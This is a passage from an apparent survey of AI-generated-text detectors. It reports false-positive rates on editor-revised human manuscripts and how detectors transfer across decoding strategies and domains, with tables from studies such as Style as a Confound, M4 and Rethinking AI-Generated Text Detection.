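Ready-made detectors can disagree completely about the same unfamiliar texts. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, collected 135,389 pairs of documents from Wordvice, a company that edits academic English. Each pair consists of a manuscript by a non-native speaker and the version revised by a professional editor. Park and colleagues ran 13 detectors at their standard settings and calculated false-positive rates on the documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in wide use. Seven of the detectors gave these results:

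| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR (transformer classifier) | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ (score-based) | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Classifier trained on the MAGE collection | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The range from 0% to 100% is mainly evidence about thresholds. The study included no machine texts, so it can't show whether a detector that flags every document still ranks human texts below machine ones, or whether one that flags none also misses every machine text. RoBERTa's 93.1% is close to the rate that Jabarian and Imas measured, so the earlier suspicion of swapped outputs applies here too.

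The effect of editing is more informative, because the author and the content stay the same within a pair. The same revisions made the MAGE-trained classifier less likely to flag a document and Fast-DetectGPT more likely to flag it. Scores also tended to change more for more heavily edited documents. These detectors respond to style even when authorship doesn't change, so a writer's risk of a false accusation can depend on whether an editor polished the text and which detector a journal uses. The documents had a median length of 950 words, so the problem isn't limited to short texts.

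### What wider training recovers

Training on several kinds of text prevents the worst failures. BERT trained on Ippolito and colleagues' mixed training set averaged 78.4% accuracy across the three decoding strategies, compared with about 64% when trained on top-k or untruncated text alone. Training on nucleus text alone did slightly better, at 79.6%. The BERT trained on the mixture was between one and ten percentage points less accurate than a BERT trained only for the strategy being tested.

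Mixing domains has had less consistent results. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* left out one of four benchmarks at a time and trained RoBERTa on the other three, either separately or together. The table shows the AUC on the benchmark left out, using the larger RoBERTa for the pooled version, and for comparison the AUC after training on that benchmark itself:

| Benchmark left out | Trained on it | One other benchmark, average | One other benchmark, best | Three others pooled |
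|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MAGE | 0.982 | 0.563 | 0.605 | 0.610 |
| FAID | 0.997 | 0.808 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 0.789 | 0.828 | 0.868 |

Pooling the training sources always beat the average single source. That is a fairer comparison than the best single source, because nobody knows in advance which source will transfer best. But pooling recovered little on MAGE, and on FAID it did worse than training on MIRAGE alone.

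The choice of training sources matters as well as their number. In *M4* (2023), detectors trained on Reddit answers usually transferred best to other domains, while those trained on arXiv abstracts or peer reviews transferred worst. Even with a varied training set, accuracy can fall sharply on a new domain. In *M4GT-Bench* (2024), RoBERTa was used to identify whether a text came from people or from one of six generators. It was correct for 97% of texts after training on every domain, but for only 36% of arXiv texts and 52% of Wikipedia texts when that domain was left out of training.

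A detector can have a high AUC on new domains and still make many errors. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* also trained RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested it on the tenth, using the same generators for training and testing. The average AUC was 0.934, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught only 58.8% of machine texts, compared with 80.1% when it had trained on all ten domains. It also gave 60.4% of the human texts a machine probability of at least 95%, so requiring a probability that high before accusing anyone would not have protected most of these writers.

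A few labelled texts from the new domain help more reliably. In the same paper, the researchers prepared a version of RoBERTa that could adapt quickly, then gave it ten human and ten machine texts from the missing MAGE domain. The true-positive rate at 1% false positives rose from 58.8% to 62.5%, and to 69.0% when they combined the adapted detector with the original one. They chose how to combine the two using the same domains on which they report results, so the 69.0% may be slightly too high. On FAID's English-test essays, further training on a full set of labelled essays raised accuracy from 72.7% to 91.5%, recovering 18.8 of the 21 points lost.

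A word-count classifier might benefit just as much from those labelled texts, since they would supply the new domain's vocabulary. The adaptation experiments tested only transformers, so a researcher who adapts a transformer to a new domain should also retrain the word-count baseline on the same texts before reporting a gain.
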